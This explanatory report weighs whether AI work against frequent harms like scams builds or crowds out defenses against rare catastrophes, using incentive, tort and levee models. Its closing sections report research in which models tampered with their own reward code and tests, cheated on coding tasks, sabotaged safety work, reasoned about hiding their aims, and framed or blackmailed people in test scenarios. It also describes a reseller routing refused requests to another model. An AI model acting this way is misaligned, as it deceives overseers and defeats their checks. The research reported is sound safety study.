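# Whether mitigations for frequent AI harms build or crowd out defenses against rare catastrophes

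## Frequent harms, rare catastrophes and how one defense can affect the other

Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude spend much of their safety effort on everyday misuse. For example, a filter blocks a request for fifty text messages that pretend to come from a bank. The same companies also prepare for a much rarer request, in which someone with the skill to use the answer asks for help making a dangerous virus spread more easily. Work on the scam filter might help the pathogen safeguard by supplying working software, experienced staff and early warning of new tricks. It might also use up the budget or lead managers to believe that misuse is under control. Governments face a similar question when they choose which AI dangers to regulate first.

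People have made both kinds of request. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud users and five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists meant harm.

### Where the line runs

A *frequent harm* is damage from AI that occurs often but is limited each time, such as a scam, harassment or harmful advice to one user. A *rare catastrophe* is an unlikely event that causes very large damage, such as the release of a pathogen made with AI help, a crippling attack on infrastructure, or loss of control over an AI system. Work on frequent harms *builds* defenses against rare catastrophes if it leaves those defenses stronger than they would otherwise have been, and *crowds them out*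 if it leaves them weaker.

Frequent harms and rare catastrophes differ in degree. The FBI's first count of AI-related scams lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses for 2025, or roughly $40,000 a complaint, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The bureau thinks the true figures may be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which California passed in 2025 for developers of the strongest models, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident (AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The 2025 scam losses come close to $1 billion but would not count, because thousands of separate frauds are not one incident. But the law's list of qualifying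 conduct includes theft "by false pretense" by a model that acts without meaningful human supervision, which is more or less a scam. One unattended AI system that stole a little over $1 billion in a single operation would therefore be a catastrophe under California law, even if it used the same methods as everyday small-time fraud.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets a much higher cutoff than California's 50 people, reserving "catastrophic" for risks that affect about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people. An attack that killed ten thousand people would be a catastrophe by California's measure but fall far short of this one. It therefore helps to check what size of event each claim about "catastrophic" AI risk refers to before comparing them.

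### The safeguards

Most work on either kind of harm relies on a few methods. *Refusal training* teaches a model to decline harmful requests. People rate the model's answers, and training reinforces whatever earns good ratings. After enough training, the model will decline to write a fake invoice, for example. A *content filter* is a separate program that checks what users send or what the model writes and blocks harmful material, so it can catch a harmful request that the model fails to refuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes filters that are versions of Claude, each designed to detect a specific type of violation. If one detects an apparent attempt to generate spam, the company can add instructions that steer Claude's answer. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the answer altogether.

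Some misuse can't be detected from any single message. *Account monitoring* means looking for patterns across a user's conversations and closing the account if the pattern is bad enough. Anthropic has software that summarizes each conversation and then analyzes the summaries together, which can expose a propaganda campaign whose individual posts look harmless.

*Red-teaming* is testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tester who tries to learn how to steal a car by asking in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another which wires to touch together. Red teams especially want to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse.

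The remaining two methods are incident reporting and frontier safety frameworks. *Incident reporting* means documenting cases in which AI did harm and sharing them with others. Under SB 53, for instance, a developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if it loses control of a frontier model and someone dies or is injured as a result. Some reporting systems also collect *near misses*, events that did little or no damage but could have done much more. A *frontier safety framework* is an AI company's published rules for testing its strongest models for catastrophic dangers and for what it does when a model crosses a danger threshold. The rules often take an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company adds tighter security, limits on use and real-time monitoring.

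### Four channels

The simplest way for one effort to help the other is for the same staff and tools to serve both. Anthropic has a single Safeguards team whose work ranges from spam to weapons, and a case from May 2026 suggests how this can help. A filter for biological content blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the accounts behind the request to a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Companies also trace and ban linked accounts to deal with fraud rings, but this one case can't show whether practice on fraud rings made the investigation quicker.

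The filters themselves may *transfer* less well, meaning that a filter made for one kind of harm may not work as well against another. A program built to recognize one specific violation shouldn't be expected to catch others, and tests have found that filters are stronger in some categories than in others. Sharing safeguards across harms can also do damage. Anthropic's filters have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) while limiting both computation and interference with innocent users. A filter that uses little computation and misses one attempt in a hundred is good enough for scams, but the same miss rate could be disastrous for pathogens, so a team that builds everything to the scam standard would tolerate too many misses on pathogens. A company can avoid this by setting standards separately, as Anthropic did when it launched recent models with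 restrictions on a wide range of biological questions. If both defenses rest on the same refusal training, one universal jailbreak could also defeat both.

Small, frequent failures can warn of rare, serious ones. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that AI companies learn from anomalies, workarounds and narrow recoveries as well as visible accidents, as organizations in very high-reliability industries do. For example, if a new phrasing tricks a chatbot into writing a phishing email, testers should promptly check whether it also works for dangerous questions about biological viruses. But warnings help only if someone notices them. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, and they note that automated monitoring already produces enough alerts to burden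 the people who must check them. A reviewer with thousands of scam alerts in the queue may take days to reach a more serious one.

**Competition for money and attention.** In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe a long struggle over scarce funding, attention and preparedness between two research communities. AI ethics has concentrated on harms such as discrimination, while AI safety mostly tries to anticipate risks from more capable systems. They used a language model to grade 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that 95.4% did not engage with the other field. This is good evidence that the fields are separate but rather weak evidence that they compete, because two groups can ignore each other without taking each other's money. Competition may be more direct inside a company. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000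 appeals from users it had banned, and about 1,700 succeeded. If people handle those appeals, they have less time for other work.

Attention to one AI danger can also spread to others. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue that the hard step is getting AI risk onto the political agenda. Once a legislature has passed rules against present harms, it can amend them to meet new threats instead of starting from nothing. They also point out that a requirement to red-team models would check for dangerous knowledge as well as toxic answers. The argument is plausible, but they offer no test of it, and legislators who have just passed an AI law might equally feel that they have dealt with AI.

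**False reassurance** is the mistake of taking a good record on frequent harms as evidence that rare catastrophes are under control. The usual examples come from studies of past disasters. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) examine the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and conclude that an organization can complete every safety process and still produce a catastrophe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators were confident in its design and discounted incidents that should have alarmed them. Such lists call for caution because they include only organizations that had disasters. Many others presumably had good routine records and justified confidence, but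 were never the subject of case studies.

A company's record on frequent harms is some evidence of how well it would prevent a rare catastrophe, mostly when the record is bad. A company that cannot keep ordinary spammers off its service is unlikely to stop a patient team of virologists. Stopping spammers is much weaker evidence that it could stop the virologists, because spammers are less capable opponents. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

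### Why the question is hard to test

The direct test would be to count catastrophes with and without heavy work on frequent harms, but catastrophes are too rare for this to work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and that an excessive focus on scam filters doubles it to 2% by taking resources from other work. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% in the first case and about 82% in the second. Since ten years without a catastrophe are likely in both cases, they would be almost no evidence of whether the focus on scam filters had raised the risk. Telling the two cases apart by counting would take centuries, during which AI would have to stay the same.

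The other obstacle is establishing what the defenses would otherwise have been. If a company hires thirty people to fight fraud, that work has crowded out a defense against catastrophe if the company would otherwise have hired thirty biosecurity specialists, but not if it would otherwise have bought more computer chips. Nobody can observe which it would have done. Comparing different companies is of limited help, because a company that cares about fraud may also care about pathogens. Strong defenses against both would then reflect cautious management rather than any effect of one on the other.

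Researchers therefore measure filter strength, company spending and response speed as substitutes. A good result on any of these does not guarantee that the safeguards prevent harm. In the chikungunya case, the filter blocked every exchange connected with the grant request, but the platform's developer had built a fallback that sent the requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. The bans were prompt, but the operator was back within days. A company can also spend heavily on safeguards that don't work.

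Expert judgment is another substitute. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. Even assuming that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. They gave weapons and cyberattacks 12%, and inequality and unemployment 11%. These figures are a useful record of what informed people believe, but events will hardly test them. If AI weapons cause no catastrophe by 2030, that won't show whether the 12% forecast was right. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed.

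### Reverse evidence

Much of the available evidence is *reverse evidence*, which concerns how preparing for, or talking about, rare catastrophes affects work on frequent harms. The complaint behind much of it is familiar from public debate. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that says it takes long-term risks seriously, objects in its statement *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that superintelligence receives "outsized attention" while highly capable existing models already need governing.

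Evidence that catastrophe work displaces routine work doesn't establish that routine work displaces catastrophe work. One reason is that the two efforts may differ in size. Suppose a company has ninety people working on frequent harms and ten on catastrophes. Moving five people to catastrophes would shrink the routine staff by about 6%, while moving five the other way would halve the catastrophe staff. A study of the first move could find a negligible effect on routine work, and that result wouldn't show how much the second move would affect catastrophe work.

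The two effects also work through different mechanisms. Tokson and colleagues argue that concern about catastrophe helps efforts against present harms because frightening prospects can attract political momentum and money. They argue that rules against present harms help with future dangers because a legislature can amend laws already on the books. Either claim could be true without the other. If a survey found that people who read about human extinction stay just as worried about biased hiring software, that would partly answer AlgorithmWatch's complaint. It would not show whether an engineer who spends the week on spam has time to test the pathogen filter.

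## Economic and legal models of when the two efforts help or displace each other

What a company rewards partly determines whether an engineer who spends the week on spam also tests the pathogen filter. Economists have long studied employees with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Legal scholars and flood researchers have studied similar problems. Most of the models from these fields are relevant to how work on frequent harms affects defenses against rare catastrophes.

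### Paying for what is easy to measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but hardly measure curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher paid this way has a reason to shift class time toward tested material. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

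In an AI company, work on scams is like teaching basic skills, because managers can measure the results by counting blocked messages, closed accounts and complaints every week. Work against engineered pathogens is more like teaching creative thinking. Its results are hard to measure, because in almost every year there is no attack whether the defense is good or bad. If managers base bonuses on what they can count, they will reward work on scams rather than work on pathogens.

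What this does to the pathogen work depends on how the two tasks interact. Suppose an employee puts effort *a* into frequent harms and effort *b* into rare catastrophes. Each unit of *a* earns a reward *w*, and each unit of *b* earns a reward *v*. The effort costs the employee

½(a² + b²) + g·a·b

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The number *g*, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how each task affects the effort the other requires. If *g* is positive, more time on scams makes time on pathogens harder to find, and if it is negative, scam work makes pathogen work easier. The reward *v* can be money, professional pride or fear of a pandemic. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers do some unmeasured teaching without extra pay.

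The employee chooses *a* and *b* to make w·a + v·b minus the cost as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more of either task brings in exactly what it costs, so w = a + g·b and v = b + g·a. Solving these two equations gives

b = (v − g·w) / (1 − g²)

and, by symmetry, a = (w − g·v) / (1 − g²). Now keep *v* at 1 and let the company raise the reward for scam work from 1 to 1.5:

| Interaction | Reward for frequent-harm work (w) | Effort on frequent harms (a) | Effort on rare catastrophes (b) |
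|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| g = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| g = −0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| g = −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The same bonus halves the catastrophe work in one company and increases it by a sixth in the other. With *g* at 0.5, a reward of 2 for scam work would reduce *b* to zero, so the employee would drop the pathogen work altogether even though they cared about it as much as before.

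A positive *g* describes a company where the same people review both kinds of alerts, or where both projects wait for the same few engineers. A negative *g* describes one where scam work produces something the other project can use, such as software that links accounts run by one person, or experience with how people get around filters. Most companies probably have both effects. The pathogen team can use a logging system built for fraud, but it gains nothing from the review of another ten thousand fraud alerts, which takes up reviewers' time. So *g* could be negative while a company is building its tools and turn positive once it is mostly running them.

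Some scam safeguards may also work against catastrophes directly, however, so less effort on catastrophe defenses doesn't always mean less protection. Suppose each unit of *a* adds *t* units of protection against catastrophes, so that total protection is *b* + *t*·*a*. A higher reward for scam work then raises total protection exactly when *t* is larger than *g*. In the company with *g* at 0.5, the bonus removes 0.33 units of *b* and adds 0.67 units of *a*. If half of the scam work transfers, the two changes cancel out, and if only a quarter does, protection falls. Determining whether scam work builds or crowds out catastrophe defenses therefore requires both a test of how well filters transfer and a record of how staff spend their time.

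Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a neglected task either by rewarding it or by rewarding competing tasks less. In the company with a positive *g*, raising *v* from 1 to 1.25 would fully offset the scam bonus. But work that nobody can measure is hard to reward, so the employer can adjust only the reward for scam work. With the cost above and no noise in the measurements, they find that the best reward for scam work is x − g·y, where *x* and *y* are what an extra unit of scam work and of catastrophe work is worth to the employer. If both are worth 1, the best reward is 0.5 when *g* is 0.5 and 1.5 when *g* is −0.5. If catastrophe work is worth three times as much as scam work and *g* is 0.5, the best reward is −0.5, so the company should in theory penalize people for fighting scams. No company would do that, but it might pay a flat salary, and Holmstrom and Milgrom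 think problems of this kind explain much of why flat salaries are so common.

An employer can also split the tasks between people. When tasks compete for attention, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the easily measured ones should go to one person and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first person. An AI company that did this would have a fraud team with targets and a biosecurity team without them. Anthropic's single Safeguards team looks like the opposite arrangement, although one team can contain many separate jobs. Splitting has a drawback when *g* is negative, because people who never work on fraud don't learn from it.

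There is some evidence that employers behave as the model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, where difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would use its own sales staff instead of independent representatives on commission. This is only modest support for applying the model to AI safety, because salespeople get feedback far more often than people guarding against pandemics. The model also assumes that the employer knows the unmeasured task is being neglected. Managers will miss this neglect if they judge the unmeasured task by results on the measured one, as BP's managers did with injury rates before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery.

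### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts create a similar imbalance. A company that injures someone normally owes compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss. After a large enough catastrophe, nobody could collect them, because the company would be bankrupt, the courts might have stopped working, or there might be no one left to bring a suit. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in either of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Even if the developer is liable for all the resulting harm, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

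In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. They would owe punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's loss, when their systems cause limited harms that could have been much worse. His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part instead of telling its supervisors. Some of them fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the developer could hardly have been sure beforehand that a system willing to do this would do nothing worse. If deploying the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of the cost of human extinction, divided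 among the people harmed in related cases.

Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the total expected harm from the defendant's conduct for which courts could not in practice make it pay. The estimate is the one that a reasonable person would have made when the company trained or deployed the system.
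- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, meaning the harm that this person actually suffered.
- CT is the total expected harm from the defendant's conduct for which courts can make it pay.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
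- EA is the average of this elasticity over all the harms that courts can compensate.

Suppose a company ran a 1-in-10,000 risk of a $1 trillion disaster, so N is $100 million. CT is $10 million, and EA is 0.5. Two patients each suffered a $1 million injury, one because the system tricked them into joining the trial and the other because it misread a dosage table. Preventing the system from deceiving patients would probably make it safer in general, so suppose that EP is 1 for the first patient, who then receives $100 million × 0.1 × 2, or $20 million. Better table reading does little to prevent disasters, so suppose that EP is 0.1 for the second, who receives $100 million × 0.1 × 0.2, or $2 million. The company therefore has much more reason to address the deception than the misreading, even though the injuries are equally bad.

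EP is close to a numerical answer to whether work on a particular frequent harm builds defenses against catastrophes, but it is hard to estimate. Weil admits that N and the elasticities are difficult to pin down, though he suggests that tests of AI models could estimate how likely a system is to be capable of a given route to catastrophe and how likely it would be to take that route. If juries got N roughly right, the formula would help with Ramakrishnan's developer. The two releases would lead to the same bankruptcies but different punitive damages, because N is about $10 billion for the safer release and about $50 billion for the more profitable one.

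The main objection is that companies would eliminate the small harms and leave the large risk in place. Weil raised it on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, in the episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, and called it a failure mode that worries him. Under the formula, if the company above halves CT without changing N, it still owes $100 million in punitive damages, but to fewer people. If it eliminates the last compensable harm, nobody can sue and it owes none of the $100 million. A company could reach that point by making its system safe, or by training the system to avoid only the offenses that leave an injured person with evidence.

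Weil replies that the formula should put heavy weight on elasticity, so that punitive damages fall mostly on harms that companies can't cheaply prevent without also reducing the larger risk. This would discourage a company from fixing dosage errors while ignoring deception. It works less well if every small harm is only loosely connected to the large risk, because the formula divides each plaintiff's elasticity by the average. If all the plaintiffs have an elasticity of 0.1, each ratio is 1, the same as if they all had an elasticity of 1.

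He also told AXRP that the lawsuits needn't happen, since companies that expect them will take care to avoid them. But the expectation has to be fairly strong. CT is an expected figure, so the rarer the lawsuits, the larger each award has to be. If the company above faced only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a single lawsuit, the award would have to be $100 billion. Weil says current insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion. With lawsuits that rare, the punitive damages would be uncollectible, which is the problem Weil designed them to solve.

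Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that the mechanism would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. An AI system that behaved well until it could take control would be one example. In the AXRP interview, he guessed that slightly different versions of such a system would often fail in smaller ways first, but he said that he didn't know, and that other policies would have to deal with dangers that give no warning. A foiled pathogen attack is an obvious near miss, but it may leave no injured person to bring a lawsuit.

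Ramakrishnan also worries that liability discourages companies from looking for dangers. A company that tests its model and records the results can use the record to show that it was careful, but a plaintiff can use it to show that the company knew about the risk, which may justify punitive damages. Weil's formula reduces this problem somewhat by counting what a company should have known as well as what it did know. Still, liability might crowd out work on large risks if companies prevent small injuries but investigate large risks less thoroughly. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits after the fact are not enough and that regulators need to check in advance whether companies are investigating properly.

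No court uses Weil's formula. Punitive damages in the United States currently require malice or recklessness, and Weil thinks changing this would probably take legislation. Predictions about how AI companies would respond to the formula are therefore theoretical.

### The levee effect

Neither model allows for the possibility that controlling small harms makes a catastrophe larger. Flood researchers have worried about this for more than eighty years. The geographer Gilbert White began to question the value of levees and dams before he finished his 1942 dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*. According to a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers pamphlet, his work showed that flood-control structures can increase damage because unsuspecting people develop the land behind them. This is called the *levee effect*. White wrote that "floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man,"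 as quoted in *Gilbert F. White, PhD*, from the Association of State Floodplain Managers (ASFPM).

Suppose that small floods cost a town $1 million a year on average, and that a once-in-200-years flood would cost $300 million. Spread over 200 years, the large flood costs $1.5 million a year, so the total expected loss is $2.5 million a year. The town builds a levee that stops the small floods but not the large one. If nobody builds behind it, the expected loss falls to $1.5 million a year. If new construction doubles the damage that the large flood would do, the expected loss rises to $3 million a year, which is more than before the levee. The levee reduces the expected loss only if the damage from the large flood stays below $500 million. At $400 million, for example, the expected loss is $2 million a year.

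In all of these cases the town will probably go decades without a flood, so its residents can't tell from experience which case they are in. The new houses also benefit the people who live in them, so a town might reasonably accept a somewhat higher flood risk to have them.

A study led by UC Davis estimated that levees in the Sny Island levee district, along the Mississippi River, prevented $51 million in damage a year. It also found that when levees overtop or fail, the long-term damage can be far worse than if the levees had never been built.

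It is fairly well established that levees attract construction. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, compared records of thousands of American levees with about 70 years of land-use data. After a levee was built, urban growth accelerated more in the floodplain behind it than in the surrounding county. Exceptions included counties where growth slowed after levees were built, and the researchers think regulation may have gradually reversed the effect.

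It is less certain whether levees usually increase the damage. *When risk reduction backfires* (Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito, 2026) reviewed 56 case studies of the levee effect and of similar effects from other flood protections. It classed 69.6% of the studies as conclusive evidence that protection had backfired, against 5.4% that found the effect absent or reduced. But 42.9% of the studies looked only at exposure, the people and property in harm's way. The review argues that exposure alone can't confirm the effect, since it leaves out how well people prepare and how they perceive the risk. Researchers also probably prefer to study places where they already suspect a problem, so the 69.6% is not an estimate of how often levees backfire.

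In AI, the safeguards that keep chatbots from embarrassing the businesses that use them are like the levee. What those businesses then hand over to AI, such as email accounts, payments and perhaps industrial equipment, is like the construction behind it. The more AI systems control, the more damage a severe failure would do. Wider use can also make a severe failure more likely, by giving attackers more opportunities, or less likely, by giving developers more experience. Towns can keep most of the benefit of a levee by limiting construction behind it. Similarly, an AI company could limit what its model can control until it has tested the model for severe failures as well as common ones.

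### Whether acceptable chatbots sped up deployment

AI safety researchers have argued about a real case of this kind, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the rating-based method behind refusal training. Companies also use RLHF to make chatbots more helpful. Some critics in the AI safety community say that it made models more useful and profitable, and so hastened the development of dangerous ones. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, one critic guessed that the chatbot had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of extra investment would have, and attributed most of its success to RLHF.

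Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the work in 2023. He mainly argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without RLHF, because training a model to imitate examples of good answers works nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT caused a sensation because it was a conversational assistant anyone could easily try, and the public had not yet noticed how good language models had become. He believed people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He estimated, calling it a wild guess, that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

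Christiano also argued that RLHF helps with harder problems, because researchers can't work productively on those until they have put basic solutions into practice and seen where they fail. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same techniques. He expected that holding RLHF back would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would be faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake.

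Some critics feared that RLHF would create a false sense of security by hiding the symptoms of a problem that developers would otherwise fix properly. Christiano replied that developers who run into such a problem would adopt RLHF later or use some cruder fix. He compared avoiding RLHF to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will make the public oppose new ones. But he did not defend all RLHF research, and wrote that each project should address a real failure.

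Christiano was defending his own work, and the figures on both sides are guesses. As with the levee, the disagreement is about how much development would have happened anyway. If other companies would soon have released equally acceptable chatbots by other means, RLHF added little to the danger. But this argument also reduces the credit that RLHF deserves. If someone else would have developed it a year later, the early work gave researchers a one-year head start on the harder problems, which is useful but much less than making that research possible.

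### Where the safety budget comes from

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can increase its spending on safety, whereas people who argue about crowding out often assume that this amount is fixed. The company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research (making models stronger), 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. It can free up computing power for safety by serving customers less or by slowing capability research. In the main scenario, halving the share for capability research slows that research by about 29%.

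Slower capability research gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to the risks of each stage and delays the better service customers would get once the company had finished its strongest model. Whether to take computing power for safety research from customers or from capability research depends on the share of the company's computing power that customers could use once that model was finished. Gan finds that if the share is more than 63.5%, taking it from customers sacrifices less. If the share is lower, capability research should contribute too.

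In Gan's main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. In a milder scenario, the chance falls from 25% to 14%. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the period of rapid development. Gan presents these figures as consequences of assumed risks, not as forecasts.

The catastrophe in the model is loss of control over AI, and the model has no separate category for frequent harms, so it provides no direct evidence on whether work against scams builds or crowds out other defenses. If anything, it addresses the reverse question of what catastrophe research takes from other activities. But it shows why a larger fraud team need not mean a smaller biosecurity team, since the money could come from serving customers a little less or from slowing capability research. How easily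 a company can do this depends on the resource. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool," but a company can't reassign a customer service agent to do a virologist's job.

### Measuring what the models leave open

These models identify the conditions under which one effort would help or displace the other, but they can't establish which conditions hold in practice. A company could estimate some of the missing numbers. It could estimate *g* by raising the targets for fraud work on some teams but not others, then recording how much time each team spends on pathogens. It could estimate *t* by running its scam safeguards against dangerous biological requests and counting how many they stop. It is much harder to estimate how much RLHF sped up deployment, because there is no AI industry without RLHF to use as a comparison.

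## Experiments that correct common misbehavior in AI models and test for severe misbehavior

Researchers can test whether correcting one fault in an AI model protects against another without waiting for a disaster. They can train a model to stop showing a common fault, or deliberately train it to start, and then count how often it does something much worse. Most of these experiments run in the same direction as the main question, from frequent harms to rare catastrophes. They also come closest to measuring *t*, the protection against catastrophes that each unit of routine work adds.

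The results depend on where the correction happens. Suppose a coding model learns during training that it can pass a test by shutting the program down before the test runs. Its developer can repair the test so that this trick is no longer rewarded. This is a *fix at the source*, because it changes what the model learns. Alternatively, the developer can leave that training unchanged and afterwards reward the model for honest, considerate answers in conversation. This *surface fix* improves behavior in the situations the developer thought to include, but the model may still have learned that cheating is rewarded.

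### Flattery and reward tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty. Early tasks rewarded flattery, such as agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded falsifying a checklist of finished work. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that calculated its own reward. In 32,768 trials, it rewrote that code 45 times to raise its score, and in seven of those cases it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A comparison model without this training never tampered with the code in 100,000 trials.

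The researchers then trained the model to stop gaming the early tasks, including the ones that rewarded flattery. This made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it, and adding ordinary harmlessness training to the series did not prevent it. Correcting a mild fault therefore built some protection against a severe one, but not enough for a developer to rely on.

The tampering was also easy to miss. It happened in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about once in 730. A developer who ran only 500 trials would have had an even chance of seeing none, and might have concluded that flattery was the model's only problem.

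### How cheating on coding tasks spread

Denison and colleagues built their tasks for the experiment, whereas *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used coding tasks from the company's real training of Claude. The researchers picked tasks that a model could pass by cheating and told the model about some of the tricks, either in its instructions or through extra training documents. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. The model learned to cheat, which researchers call *reward hacking*. It is a common nuisance for programmers, who receive code that passes its tests but doesn't work.

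The model's behavior on unrelated tests worsened at about the same point in training, although nothing had rewarded it for behaving that way. When the researchers asked it a simple question about its goals, roughly half of its responses included reasoning about how to look well behaved while hiding other aims. When it worked as a coding agent on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Models that had not learned to cheat showed no such decline. The spread of a narrow fault into generally bad behavior is called *emergent misalignment*.

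MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried the standard fix, refusal and helpfulness training on chat-style prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training eliminated misbehavior on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. A company that tested only conversations would have been falsely reassured, because its results would have been accurate but would not have covered the situations in which the model still misbehaved.

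Three other measures did better. One prevented the model from learning to cheat, which fixes the problem at its source. Another made the safety training more varied, so that it covered more than chat. This is still a surface fix by the definition above, but its better result suggests that ordinary chat training falls short partly because it is too narrow.

In the third measure, *inoculation prompting*, the developer tells the model during training that cheating on the tasks is acceptable. The model still cheated, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues think this is because the text that models learn from links cheating with bad character, so a model that cheats against instructions comes to act like a bad character in general. If they are right, giving permission addresses the source of the broader misbehavior by changing what cheating implies about the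 model's character.

Inoculation mostly eliminated the more dangerous behavior but did not make the model cheat less often on code, so a manager who tracked only the cheating would have seen no improvement. Fixing the coding tasks themselves would have reduced both problems. Fixing the tasks is therefore the better example of routine work that builds defenses against catastrophe, provided that the developer can find the flaws in them.

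### Attempts to repeat the result

Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so outsiders have had to rebuild the experiment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), did so in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. For comparison, they trained models the same way with the tricks disabled.

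All four models learned to cheat when their instructions described the tricks, but severe misbehavior didn't increase consistently. Most of the increase came from two tests. In one, the model is a trading assistant that can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. In the other, it can use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would detect its misbehavior. The larger Olmo model framed the colleague in 27% of trials in its worst run, but its average rate of misbehavior across all the tests was only 6.4%. The largest GPT-OSS model's rate barely changed. When the researchers taught the tricks through documents instead, one run of the smaller Olmo model framed the colleague 65% of the time. But its comparison model had also become more prone to misbehavior, so cheating may not explain all of the increase.

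Inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in this replication. But Golechha, Black and Bloom agreed with a reader that their results provide little evidence about whether it works, because there was so little misbehavior to reduce and the error bars were so wide.

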